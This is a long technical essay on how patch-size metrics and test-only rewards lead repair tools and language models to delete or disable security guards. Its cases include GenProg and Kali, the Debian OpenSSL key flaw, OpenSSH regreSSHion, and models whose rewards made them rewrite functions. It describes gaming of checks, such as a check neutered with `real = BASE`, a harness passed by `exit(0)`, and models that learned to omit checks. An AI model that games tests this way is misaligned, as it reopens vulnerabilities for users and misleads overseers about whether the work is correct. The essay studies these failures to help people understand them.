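Minimising size can also remove an existing guard, depending on how size is measured. Suppose all eight lines are in place and the company moves its old files to `/mnt/archive`, with a link to it in the base folder. A new test requests an old file, and it fails because part B follows the link and refuses any file outside the base folder. The right fix names the archive as a second permitted folder, which takes one new line and one replaced line. Deleting B also makes the test pass. The other tests still pass because part A refuses `../secret`, but `/etc/passwd` is available again. The deletion scores much better than the right fix on net lines, ties with it on changed lines, and scores worse on token edit distance.

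Disabling the check takes an even smaller edit. The first line of B computes the path's real location. If a patch changes that line to `real = BASE`, the next line compares the base folder with itself and never rejects a path. Part B is still in the file and looks like a guard, but it has no effect. The early `return` in the bank's fraud check works in a similar way. The `real = BASE` patch scores better than the right fix on every measure, though deleting B scores better still on net lines.

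The remaining way to make a patch too small is to fix one caller instead of the shared cause. Suppose `download` has neither A nor B, and both a web page and a mobile app call it. The failing test sends `../secret` through the web page. A two-line check in the web page's code can refuse any name that contains a folder, which also blocks `/etc/passwd` there. The app still passes every name to `download` unchecked. The right fix is to put the three lines of B into `download`, where they protect both callers.

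In each cell of this table, the bad patch comes first and the right fix second. The excess is that of the bad patch over the right fix, in changed lines:

| Route | Changed lines | Net lines | Token edit distance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard left out | 4, 6 | +4, +6 | 24, 53 | −2 |
| Guard deleted | 3, 3 | −3, +1 | 30, 17 | 0 |
| Check disabled | 2, 3 | 0, +1 | 8, 17 | −1 |
| One caller patched | 2, 3 | +2, +3 | 16, 30 | −1 |

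The figures for deletion depend on the length of the right fix. If that fix took ten lines, counting changed lines would also favour deletion. The result for callers is even less general. Minimising size puts the fix in the wrong place here only because the tests reach one caller. If they covered both the web page and the app, fixing the callers would take two checks of two lines each, so the three-line fix in the shared function would be smaller. Luo and colleagues list fixing callers instead of the root cause among the habits that make patches longer, for example when a model wraps a call in code that catches errors.

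### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the ways a proxy can fail into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction is useful because the types need different remedies, but guards removed to make a patch smaller don't fit neatly into any one type.

Regressional failure happens because a proxy equals the goal plus some noise. Picking the highest score partly selects for lucky noise, so the winner is usually less good than its score suggests. Size is a noisy sign of correctness. Zhan and colleagues found correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 between making a smaller edit and passing the tests in two small models. In the simple model of regressional failure, the noise is independent of the goal, so choosing a high score still helps on average. With patch size, the error favours incorrect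 patches, because leaving out a needed line improves the score and damages the program. Two of the six passing patches for `download` are correct, so picking one at random would succeed a third of the time, but the smallest is incorrect.

Extremal failure fits better. It happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. The smallest correct patch for `download` is 6 lines. Between 6 and 60 lines, a smaller patch may well be better, but every patch under 6 lines is wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant call a break like this a change in regime. In practice, nobody knows where the boundary lies without already having a correct patch.

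Causal failure occurs when somebody changes the proxy directly and the goal doesn't change with it. Understanding a bug tends to make a programmer's fix both short and right, but cutting lines from a finished patch makes it short without adding any understanding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a close parallel in which the proxy is length instead of brevity. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting by its score then gives longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant's nearest category is metric manipulation, in which somebody changes only the metric, as when a teacher alters a grade. Deleting a guard differs because it also changes the program itself, whereas altering a grade doesn't reduce what the pupil knows.

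The adversarial variety requires somebody with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story of a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. A contractor who is paid for short patches and knowingly disables a check would fit this variety. Delta debugging can remove the same check, but it has no goals. A trained model may be in between, since it can learn to leave out checks because shorter answers scored higher, without any plan to deceive. Manheim and Garrabrant's "non-causal cobra effect", a subtype in which incentives merely intensify regressional or extremal failure, describes such a model reasonably well.

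Some of the misfit comes from the categories. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. For simplicity, Manheim and Garrabrant also work with a single metric, while patch minimisation uses two. The tests determine which patches qualify, and size is used to choose among them. In the disabled check example, the patch exploits a gap in the tests, and the size score only favours that way of exploiting it.

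The categories also leave out the attacker, who arrives after the program is in use and has no influence on how anyone measures the patch. The attacker matters because q measures only how likely the tests are to fail without the guard. Ordinary users of the download page might never type `/etc/passwd`, so a test suite modelled on their requests would give a q close to zero. But an attacker who wants the server's files will try absolute paths early on.

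## Deleted functionality in automated program repair

Automated repair tools were deleting working code years before language models wrote patches, and GenProg is the best-documented example. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced the tool and used it to repair ten C programs. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to sixteen.

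### How GenProg makes a patch

GenProg needs a faulty program, a test that fails because of the bug, and a few tests that already pass. It imitates evolution, making many altered copies of the program and keeping those that do best on the tests. One of the ten programs computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In Python it would look like this:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if a == 0:
        print(b)
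    while b != 0:
        if a > b:
            a = a - b
        else:
            b = b - a
    print(a)
    exit()
```

Given 0 and 55, the program prints the right answer, 55, but never stops, because the loop keeps subtracting 0 from 55. GenProg repairs it in five steps:

1. It runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. Its changes will go mostly to statements that only the failing test reaches, which here means `print(b)`.
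2. It creates 40 variants of the program by changing a few of these statements. It deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps the two, each with a probability of one third. The copies come from elsewhere in the same program, so GenProg never writes a new statement.
3. It compiles each variant and runs the tests. A variant earns one point for every originally passing test that it still passes, and ten for passing the test that failed. A variant that doesn't compile scores zero.
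4. It favours the variants with higher scores, combines parts of them, mutates the results and tests again. It stops when a variant passes every test, or after ten generations.
5. It compares the successful variant with the original program and uses delta debugging to discard edits that the tests don't need.

In the example, a successful variant inserts `exit()` and `a = a - b` after `print(b)`. The program stops before the subtraction can run, so the last step removes it and leaves a correct one-line fix. Across the ten programs, this step reduced the average patch from 53.7 lines to 4.0.

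Patch size is not part of the score in step 3 and matters only in step 5, after the search has ended. Shrinking the patch can then restore a line that the search deleted unnecessarily, because a deletion counts as an edit.

### The web server that refused every form

One of the ten programs was nullhttpd, a small web server. Browsers use a POST request to send data to a server, for example from a form, and the request includes the length of the data. nullhttpd did not check this number, so an attacker who gave a negative length could make the server write outside the memory reserved for the data and then take control of the machine.

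The faulty copying happened in the function `ReadPOSTData`. Another function, `cgi_main`, also copied POST data, but only after checking that the length was greater than zero. Weimer and colleagues gave GenProg six passing tests, one of which sent an ordinary POST request. GenProg found a patch that stopped calling `ReadPOSTData`, so only `cgi_main` copied the data. The final patch was five lines long, removed the vulnerability and kept POST working. The server's developers had instead added a check to `ReadPOSTData`.

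Weimer and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the POST test. This time GenProg disabled POST, and the patched server returned an error message for every POST request. Le Goues and colleagues explain that only the failing test now ran the POST code, so GenProg concentrated its changes there, and deleting the code was "the most expedient way" to pass all the tests.

They consider this acceptable as a quick fix because it is safer than the common practice of running a server in read-only mode after an alarm. That is reasonable if the operator knows POST is off, but the operator can't learn this from the remaining tests, which all pass.

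GenProg's developers, Weimer and colleagues, reported other losses of functionality. To stop an infinite loop in `indent`, which formats source code, GenProg deleted the code that handles one style of comment. In `atris`, a Tetris game, it deleted the call that builds the path to the player's settings file, so every player got the default settings. They concluded that their method aggressively removes functionality that no test checks.

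Qi and colleagues judged the early patches more harshly. Among the 11 defects in GenProg's first two papers, they found correct patches only for those in two example programs of fewer than 30 lines, so they did not count the nullhttpd patch as correct. They may have examined the nullhttpd patch that was generated without the POST test.

### From 55 repairs to two

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. AE, a related tool that searches systematically instead of at random, reportedly patched 54 of the same 105 defects. RSRepair, another related tool, uses random search instead of evolution and makes only one edit per patch. Its developers tried it on 24 of the defects that GenProg had reportedly fixed, and reported that it fixed all of them.

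Qi and colleagues applied the published patches, ran the programs on the test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They then examined each plausible patch by hand. For RSRepair they looked at the first five patches for each defect.

| | GenProg | AE | RSRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 105 | 24 |
| Reported as fixed | 55 | 54 | 24 |
| With a plausible patch | 18 | 27 | 10 |
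| With a correct patch | 2 | 3 | 2 |

GenProg often produced several patches for one defect. Of its 414 patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. Qi and colleagues wrote tests that expose the fault in each plausible but incorrect patch they analysed, so readers don't have to rely on the researchers' judgement alone.

Two programs account for all 304 of GenProg's implausible patches. One is libtiff, whose test scripts mostly checked only the exit code. The other is the interpreter for the PHP programming language, for which only 29 of 196 patches were plausible. The script that ran the interpreter's tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test program ran it on the patched interpreter. A patch could therefore break the script that was supposed to check it. In the slides for their paper, Qi and colleagues show an accepted patch that reduces the interpreter to this:

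```c
main() { exit(0); }
```

GenProg's test program counted exit code zero as a pass, so an interpreter that exited immediately with code zero passed without running the tests. Crashes could also count as passes, because the test program discarded the lower eight bits of the operating system's status number, which indicate a crash, before checking for zero.

These errors explain most of the gap between 55 and 18 defects, but not the gap between 18 and 2. The patches for the other 16 defects are wrong even though they give the right output on every test input. Most of them make a failing test pass by removing or bypassing the code it exercises, which is called functionality deletion. Qi and colleagues counted a patch as a deletion if it behaved like removing a single statement or block, or like inserting a single `return` or `exit`, however complicated its text looked. By that standard, 104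 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were deletions, as were 22 of AE's 27 and 37 of RSRepair's 44.

GenProg's 95% figure is inflated because some defects have many patches. The slides' counts by defect are 14 of 18 for GenProg, 22 of 27 for AE and 8 of 10 for RSRepair, or about four in five for each tool.

Deletion is sometimes the right fix. GenProg's two correct repairs each delete an `if` statement that the developers also removed. Qi and colleagues also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the program does rather than bugs.

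### What the patches removed

One of the deleted guards was an integer overflow check in libtiff. Programs that read images often multiply the number of items in a file by the size of each item to work out how much memory they need. If the result is too large for the number format, it wraps round to a small number. For example, 1,073,741,825 items of 4 bytes need 4,294,967,300 bytes, which a 32-bit number stores as 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes and writes far beyond them. An integer overflow check prevents this by rejecting such files.

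The check in libtiff mistakenly refused some valid input. One test contained such input, but no test contained input that the check was right to refuse, so no test would fail if the check were removed. The generated patches removed it, which reopened CVE-2006-2025, a known security hole that could let a remote attacker run their own code. The same thing happened in the compiler fbc, where a check against writing past the end of a buffer was too cautious. The patches deleted the check and allowed the overflow.

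In both programs, the right fix was to correct the condition, but the tools deleted the checks instead. The same thing happened to the hypothetical file-download function when a new test made part B look wrong, although the tools here did not favour short patches.

Other patches removed ordinary features. A patch for gzip left it unable to decompress non-zero files, and one for PHP stopped it from setting array elements to whole numbers. Some patches removed code that sets a variable's initial value, so whether the program worked depended on what was already in memory. Others removed code that releases memory after use, which avoided a crash but usually made the program use more and more memory. Human programmers sometimes do the same when they can't find a memory bug.

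Le Goues and colleagues describe a different PHP repair in enough detail to follow a deletion into the programs that depend on it. The function `str_replace` replaces every occurrence of one piece of text with another. PHP handled single-character searches in a separate routine, which could miscalculate the length of a very long result. GenProg's patch replaced several lines with this condition:

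```c
if (Z_STRLEN_P(search) != 1) {
```

PHP no longer makes a replacement when the search text is exactly one character long. For example, a call to replace every underscore with a space returns the text unchanged, with no error message.

To find out how much this mattered, Le Goues and colleagues replayed 12,375 requests to their department's PHP room-booking system. The patch had little effect on the number of requests the system answered correctly. The system called `str_replace` in 28 places, but 11 of those calls searched for more than one character and many of the others rarely ran. The researchers also sent 100,000 randomly generated requests to each of three patched programs, including PHP, and found no new failures.

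A few of the 28 uses cleaned text before it became part of a database command, so that visitors could not insert their own commands. The booking system stayed safe because it also cleaned the text with another function. A program that relied on `str_replace` alone would have lost this protection even though its own code had not changed, and neither ordinary nor random requests would be likely to reveal the loss.

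Some of the code GenProg removed was unnecessary. In openldap, a directory server, its patch deleted a loop that handled message tags numbered above 127. The server's requests use only about 30 tags, so the deletion did no harm. An untested line may be useless or vital, and the test results don't show which.

### A tool that only deletes

If most of the plausible patches were deletions, a much simpler tool should do as well. Qi and colleagues built one and called it Kali. It makes only three kinds of edit, in this order:

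1. It forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false.
2. It inserts a `return` before a statement.
3. It removes a statement, along with anything inside it.

Kali ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be connected with the failing test, tries these edits on the top 500, and accepts a patch that gives correct output on every test input. It had at most 1,700 candidates to try per defect, while the earlier tools seem to have had tens of thousands. It usually found its patches within an hour.

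On the 105 defects, Kali produced plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, matching AE and beating GenProg on both counts. Kali also searched the whole program, whereas GenProg's developers had to tell their tool which file to change. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts before running Kali, so its 27 is comparable with the plausible counts for the other tools, but not with the 55 and 54 originally reported for those tools.

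Kali has no rule about patch size, but its edits are about as small as edits can be, like the early `return` in the bank's fraud check or `real = BASE` in the download function. Its results therefore show how often such small edits pass real programs' tests. For 24 of the 105 defects, at least one Kali patch passed the tests but none was correct.

Qi and colleagues recommend Kali for finding bugs rather than fixing them. For 13 of those 24 defects, Kali's patch changes a line that the developers' fix also changes. Although deleting a check is a poor repair, the patch can help a programmer find which check to examine.

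### Why tests accept deletions and searches find them

The tests determine whether a deletion can pass. In nullhttpd, adding one POST request to the suite ruled out the bad patch. Similarly, for the 105 defects, Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect, and produced none after they added two more tests.

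Better tests removed the bad patches in both studies but led to a good one only for nullhttpd, where GenProg could reuse the safe copying code in `cgi_main`. For most of the other defects, the program probably contained no suitable code to reuse. SPR, a later tool, could build correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have built only 3 of those patches.

Tests don't explain why GenProg arrives at a deletion when a better patch is available. Part of the answer is in its mutation step. Once it has decided to change a statement, it deletes that statement one time in three. It also makes an insertion one time in three, but it picks the inserted statement at random from the whole program. nullhttpd has 1,040 statements, so the probability of inserting one particular statement at that point is:

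- 1/3 × 1/1,040 = 1/3,120

Deleting a given statement is about a thousand times more likely than making any one specific insertion after it. Inserting a `return` or `exit` is more likely than most other insertions because a program usually contains many copies of them. These insertions also bypass code.

GenProg's scoring doesn't correct for this, because most of the 105 defects had only one failing test. A variant that is halfway to a good fix still fails that test, so it scores no better than the original program. Qi and colleagues argue that without partial credit, GenProg's evolution can turn into a random search, which tends to end at whatever passing patch is easiest to find. RSRepair searches at random by design, and its developers reported that it found patches faster than GenProg.

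Banning deletions would have cut both of GenProg's correct patches, so it seems better to give the search more useful things to add. ClearView, a tool from 2009, monitors a program during normal use and learns rules that always hold. If an attack later breaks one of these rules, ClearView adds a check that enforces it. In its evaluation, a hostile team tried to exploit ten security holes in Firefox, and ClearView's patches closed nine of them. The patched browser also correctly displayed 57 harmless web pages that ClearView had not seen. Qi and colleagues judged at least four of the nine patches fully correct, although ClearView's aim was only to keep the browser running.

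### Results on held-out tests

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how badly plausible patches overfit by using held-out tests, which are tests not used to write or optimise a patch. The study collected 998 faulty programs submitted by students in an introductory C course. The six assignments were small, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

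Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated most of the other, held-out suite automatically from a correct solution. The tools tried to repair programs using the instructor's tests, and the researchers evaluated the patches on the held-out tests. Of the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests, GenProg found patches for 59.9% and RSRepair (which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) for 57.1%. The median patch from either tool passed all the instructor's tests and 75% of the held-out tests. AE's median patch passed 50% of the held-out tests.

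A patched program that fails a quarter of its held-out tests may still be better than the original. But when the original program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Programs that mostly work have more working behaviour to lose, and most programs in daily use are probably of this kind.

Smith and colleagues also gave the tools a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's suite, and the patches did worse on the held-out tests when the tools had fewer tests. The patches did much worse when the researchers swapped the suites, using the generated tests for repair and the instructor's tests for evaluation. Automatically generated tests may therefore protect less behaviour than their number suggests.

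The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the students. The students couldn't see the instructor's tests, but they could submit as often as they liked and were told how many tests they had passed. They were beginners, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional programmers. The study is also a weak guide to security because attackers have no reason to target such small programs, one of which finds the median of three numbers.

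### How much of this is about size

Smith and colleagues found that shrinking a patch doesn't reduce overfitting. Earlier researchers had claimed that it does, which would make sense if the harm came from stray edits. The nullhttpd experiment suggests why it doesn't. When the test suite had no POST request, disabling POST was the edit that made the failing test pass. Delta debugging removes only edits that the tests don't need, so it had to keep the harmful one.

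This result doesn't show that shrinking makes patches worse, and it provides little evidence about the effect of a size penalty. A size penalty applied during the search favours a short deletion over a longer fix that works in a different way. Delta debugging never compares the two, and none of GenProg's results come from a search with a size penalty.

RSRepair comes closer to minimising patch size, because it limits every patch to a single edit. Its patches passed 72.1% of the held-out tests on average, compared with 68.7% for GenProg's. The limit may have helped a little or not at all, since the two tools also search differently. DirectFix does look for the smallest change, but it counts deletions towards the size of that change, so its good results don't contradict the claim that minimising patch size can remove needed lines.

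Patch size bears on how people judged GenProg's patches. GenProg's developers had asked why their tool could fix bugs with simple patches when humans had written complex ones. Qi and colleagues answer that the simple patches were wrong and that the complex ones were long because the bugs required it. They also discuss an earlier study in which programmers answered questions about patched code. The programmers were as accurate on code with GenProg's patches as on code with human ones, and needed less effort. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is less surprising given that most of GenProg's patches delete functionality, which leaves less to understand. The study does not show whether the programmers noticed that the patches were incorrect.

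These tools are outdated, and their error rates don't apply to current ones. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 105 (95%) were incorrect. In 2025, an estimated 11.0% of plausible patches on SWE-bench were incorrect. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. Some of the improvement came before language models. By 2015, Prophet, which learned from successful human patches which candidates to prefer, had produced plausible patches for 42 of GenProg's 105 defects and correct ones for 15, according to the slides by Qi and colleagues.

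Language models can write new statements instead of copying existing ones at random, so a deletion is no longer a thousand times easier to find than the right insertion. Weak tests remain a problem, however. In 2026, the Kimi-2.6 network programs passed their tests despite lacking an overlap check.

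## Security lines removed in reviewed code

Besides testing a patch, many projects have another programmer read it, and that reader may notice a missing line that no test covers. But two serious security holes began when experienced developers approved a change that removed such a line. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, removed one from its copy of the encryption library OpenSSL in 2006, and the remote-login program OpenSSH lost one in 2020. No size target is known to have caused either change, so neither is evidence against size metrics. Both show how much damage a short deletion can do and why reviewers miss the danger.

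### Two identical lines in OpenSSL

Programs use OpenSSL to create secret keys, which are safe only if nobody can guess them. OpenSSL generates these keys from a pool of unpredictable data. The function `RAND_add` mixes new data into the pool and keeps a running estimate of the pool's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the data is. Another function, `RAND_bytes`, produces random bytes from the pool, but returns an error if the estimate is too low.

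The same line of code appears in both functions, as Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, points out:

```c
/* line 247 */
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);

/* line 467 */
#ifndef PURIFY
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
#endif
```

Lines 247 and 467 both mix the contents of `buf` into the pool. Line 247 is in `RAND_add`, where `buf` holds the data the caller wants to add, including random data from the operating system. Line 467 is in `RAND_bytes`, where `buf` is the memory that will receive the random output, so mixing in its existing contents adds little, if any, randomness.

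Line 467 causes many warnings from Valgrind, a tool that reports when a running program uses memory that has not been set. Line 247 causes them less often, when a caller passes a partly filled buffer. The `#ifndef PURIFY` instruction lets programmers leave out line 467 when they use Purify, a similar tool.

On 19 April 2006, Debian received a bug report titled *valgrind-clean the RNG* (Debian, 2006). On 1 May, the maintainer of Debian's OpenSSL package asked the OpenSSL developers' public mailing list about removing two lines from the random number generator (RNG). He wrote that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG", but that the pool might receive less entropy. A little over three hours later, someone with an openssl.org address replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reproduces the exchange.

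The next morning, another reader of the list replied that he had built OpenSSL with the PURIFY option and debugged a program with no warnings from the library. That option leaves out line 467 and keeps line 247, so he had described a safe fix that needed no code changes. He too supported removing the uninitialised data, and Debian removed both lines.

### 32,767 keys

Without line 247, `RAND_add` discarded the data that callers gave it but still raised its estimate of the entropy. The check in `RAND_bytes` therefore kept passing, and the function never returned an error, even though the estimate no longer reflected the actual entropy.

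The only unpredictable thing left in the pool was the process ID, a number that Linux gives to each running program. Debian systems could therefore generate only 32,767 different SSH keys of any given type and size, one for each process ID, which is about 15 bits of entropy. An attacker could produce all the keys in advance and try each one. Two days after Debian announced the problem, a reader commenting on Edge's article reported that the Metasploit project, which publishes tools for testing attacks, had already posted lists of the keys.

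Edge reports a larger number, 256,000 entries in a program that detects weak keys, and infers 18 bits of entropy from it. The two figures are probably compatible, since the program covers several kinds of key and each kind has its own set of 32,767 keys.

People copy their public keys to the servers they log in to, so even a server that had never run Debian could accept a weak key. According to Florian Weimer's security advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (2008), even a strong DSA key was compromised if its owner had used it for signing on an affected machine. Debian suspended key-based logins on its own servers and reset every password.

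According to the advisory, published on 13 May 2008, the first vulnerable package dates from 17 September 2006, nearly 20 months earlier. Debian's bug log lists the Valgrind problem as fixed in an earlier package, on 14 May 2006. If that package already lacked line 247, the vulnerability existed for one day less than two years before the advisory.

### Why line 247 looked unnecessary

The message to the mailing list gave the file, the line numbers and the two lines, but didn't name the functions that contained them. Without the names, the lines looked the same. Somebody had already marked one as optional, so readers would naturally assume the other was too. Cox suspects that the developers answered without opening the file, and he thinks a proper side-by-side review of the old and new versions would probably have exposed the mistake.

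The people in the exchange may have been discussing different changes. One of Cox's readers objected that agreeing to a removal "if it helps with debugging" is different from approving it for everyone's computers. Cox replied that he had not noticed this interpretation, but that the messages could be read that way.

If a proxy influenced this decision, it was the number of Valgrind warnings. The maintainer made the warnings stop by removing the code that triggered them, much as GenProg made failing tests pass by removing the code they exercised. Because warnings came from several callers, he argued that the fault must lie in the function they shared, `RAND_add`. The problem was in the callers that passed partly filled buffers, although fixing a shared cause is often right, as it was for the file-download function with two callers. According to Cox, somebody who reported the warnings to Debian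 had already proposed a correct fix.

The generator's output still looked random within any one process, but another process with the same ID produced the same stream of bytes. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught the fault.

Generating thousands of keys on one machine might not have revealed this either. Linux usually assigns process IDs in sequence, so each new process would have had a different ID, and therefore a different key, until the IDs began to repeat. Comparing keys from many machines would have worked better. If all 32,767 keys are equally likely, a collection of 214 has an even chance of containing a duplicate.

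A more direct test would start the generator twice with the same process ID, feed it different data each time, and require different output. It would have passed before the change and failed afterwards. Keeping the process ID constant is not difficult, and Metasploit did so to produce its lists. But a programmer would write this test only after considering that `RAND_add` might add nothing.

Luciano Bello, who reported the problem, found it by accident. He needed many prime numbers for a project and noticed that some of them kept repeating.

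### A guard lost in a rewrite

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server gives each visitor 120 seconds to log in by default. When the time runs out, the operating system sends an alarm signal, which interrupts whatever the server is doing and runs a function called a signal handler.

The interruption can come while the server is halfway through updating its record of which memory is in use. If the handler then uses that record, the record may be corrupted, so a handler should call only functions that are safe to run at any moment. On most Linux systems, the function that writes to the system log is unsafe to call from a handler because it reserves and releases memory. An attacker who times the interruption well enough can take full control of the machine without logging in.

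Mark Dowd reported this flaw in 2006. On 18 August that year, the developers of the OpenBSD operating system, who also write OpenSSH, shortened the handler's exit path and credited him. Portable OpenSSH, the version for other systems, also gained a guard in `sigdie`, the function that the handler calls to stop the program. The guard is an `#ifdef DO_LOG_SAFE_IN_SIGHAND` with a matching `#endif`, and the compiler includes the lines between them only on systems where logging from a handler is safe. On all other systems, `sigdie` only exited.

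In October 2020, djm (2020), in *revised log infrastructure for OpenSSH*, replaced the logging functions so that each message could record which file, function and line it came from. In simplified code, with the old and new versions of `sigdie` lined up, the change looks like this:

```diff
-sigdie(message)
+sshsigdie(file, function, line, message)
 {
-#ifdef DO_LOG_SAFE_IN_SIGHAND
-    write_log(message);
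-#endif
+    write_log(file, function, line, message);
     _exit(1);
 }
```

Removing the guard shortened the function by two lines. The logging code was already in the file, and the compiler now included it again on Linux, so the running program did more.

The security company Qualys found the result and named it regreSSHion. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) lists three periods:

| Portable OpenSSH version | Open to the flaw? |
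|---|---|
| Before 4.4p1 | Yes, unless separately patched |
| 4.4p1 up to, but not including, 8.5p1 | No |
| 8.5p1 up to, but not including, 9.8p1 | Yes |

Qualys contacted the developers on 19 May 2024, three years and seven months after the change, and published its findings on 1 July. In its tests on a 32-bit Debian system, an attack took six to eight hours on average. According to OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024), an attack on 64-bit systems was believed possible but had not yet been demonstrated.

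### What the reviewer could see

The 2020 change had a reviewer. Its commit message ends with "ok markus@", which at OpenBSD usually means that another developer has approved the change. There was also a complete diff to review, which the OpenSSL developers never got.

The diff for Portable OpenSSH removes the old `sigdie` in a run of eight similar logging functions and adds its replacement, `sshsigdie`, about 160 lines further down, among other new functions. A reader who goes through the additions finds nothing wrong with `sshsigdie`, because it closely resembles its neighbours. To notice the missing guard, the reader has to remember that one of the eight old functions differed from the rest. No comment explains the difference, although the name in the `#ifdef` is a strong hint.

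The reviewer may never have seen this diff. OpenBSD has its own, safer logging function, so it did not need the guard, and its *log.c* (Ylonen, 2020) had none in `sigdie` just before the change. The approval also appears in OpenBSD's history, with the same message. It therefore seems likely that the reviewer approved the OpenBSD version, which had no guard, and that the developers dropped the guard when they carried the change over to the portable version. The automatic email announcing the portable commit went out 19 minutes after the time recorded for the OpenBSD one, which left little time for a second review, and the message mentions only one approval.

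Anyone who reviewed later changes had even less chance of noticing that the guard was gone, because a diff doesn't show lines that earlier changes removed. OpenBSD's history of its logging code lists eight more changes in the following six months, all made to code that already lacked the guard. One of them, made the day after the rewrite, gave matching parameters to the functions that end the program.

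Ordinary tests did not catch the missing guard either. If a test lets a login time out and checks that the server closes the connection, it passes with or without the guard. The unguarded version also writes a message to the log, which could look like an improvement. Even a test designed to hit the dangerous moment would have needed many attempts. Qualys needed about 10,000 on average, which takes three hours and 20 minutes at 100 connections every 120 seconds.

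A test for the guard could be quick. On a system where logging from the handler is unsafe, the test would let a login time out, then fail if `sigdie` had written anything to the log. Alternatively, an automated check could list every function the handler can reach and reject any that are unsafe there. To write either one, somebody would have to know why `sigdie` was silent, and the two lines that the rewrite removed were the only record of this inside the function.

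Eventually, a public report to OpenSSH said that its server could freeze inside the alarm handler. Qualys saw the report while it was still working on an attack for 64-bit systems. It recognised the cause and contacted the developers at once.

### How a size measure would have ranked the changes

Nobody was trying to save lines, but we can still compare the size of each patch with that of a safer alternative. For OpenSSL, the alternative is to remove only line 467, which would have stopped most of the warnings but not the rarer ones from line 247. For OpenSSH, it is the same rewrite with the guard copied into the new function.

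| Change | Changed lines | Net lines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, only line 467 removed | 1 | −1 |
| OpenSSL, both lines removed | 2 | −2 |
| OpenSSH rewrite with the guard | 287 | +23 |
| OpenSSH rewrite without the guard | 285 | +21 |

The dangerous version has the lower net line count in both cases. It also changes fewer lines in the OpenSSH case, but in the OpenSSL case the safe version changes fewer, because the mistake there was to delete too much. A strict instruction to change as little as possible might have prevented the deletion of line 247.

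In the OpenSSH patch, the guard accounts for two of the 285 changed lines, so leaving it out makes the patch only 0.7% smaller. A human author with a size target would hardly have bothered to omit it, but an optimiser might, since it responds to any consistent difference in score. At the earlier penalty of 0.02 per line, omitting a two-line guard raises the expected score unless the tests catch its absence at least 4% of the time. Ordinary tests had almost no chance of catching either of these deletions.

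The OpenSSH rewrite was also large, with 285 changed lines, well above the size that Google calls reasonable. Moving the functions in one patch and changing them in another might have made the missing guard easier to spot. A limit on the size of each patch could therefore have helped the reviewer, even though a reward for saving lines would have favoured leaving out the guard.

Deleting two lines opened this hole, and the repairs varied widely in size. OpenSSH moved the unsafe logging out of the handler and into a separate process, as part of a much larger redesign. Qualys warned that companies maintaining older versions might find this hard to adopt, and suggested disabling the few logging lines in `sshsigdie` instead. CentOS, another version of Linux, added two lines that restored a guard under a new name.

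### Reviewers and size targets

These two cases don't show how often reviewers miss a deletion. We know about them because someone eventually found the holes, but when a reviewer notices a missing guard before release, no security advisory follows. OpenSSL and OpenSSH are also unusual because they are old, security-critical C programs that many people have an interest in examining. A similar deletion in a less important program might do less harm or stay hidden longer.

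They also can't show whether a size target makes reviewers worse at noticing such deletions. To measure that, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same patches with and without a target, and remove a needed line from some of the patches. The programmers in Zhu and colleagues' comparison usually found the less heavily edited patch easier to review, but they did not judge which was safer. A missing guard can make a patch easier to read because the reviewer has one fewer condition to think about.

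## Language models rewarded or told to make smaller changes

The effect of a size target is easier to study in language models than in human reviewers, because researchers can train one copy of a model with the target and another without it, then give both the same bugs. Several groups have done this, and others have told a model to write less code. Almost all of them judge the programs by tests, so their figures don't count missing safety checks that no test covers.

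### What models learn from tests alone

Developers often train a coding model with a reward of 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails. The model then earns as much for rewriting a whole function as for correcting one operator. Ke and colleagues trained models with this reward on faulty programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips, and tracked the edit cost:

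- edit cost = (lines inserted, deleted or replaced) ÷ (lines in the faulty program)

The models passed more tests as training went on, but their edit cost also rose, eventually above 0.6, or more than six edited lines for every ten in the program.

One example from Ke and colleagues is a function that rounds a number, given as text, to the nearest integer. Halves should round away from zero, so −14.5 becomes −15, but the faulty version rounds them towards zero. Correcting two lines fixes it. The model trained on tests alone rewrote the function instead, and its version turns −14.5 into −14. Ke and colleagues also criticise the rewrite for dropping the original's check for empty text. But that check never worked, because the original converts the text to a number first, and Python stops with an error if the text is empty.

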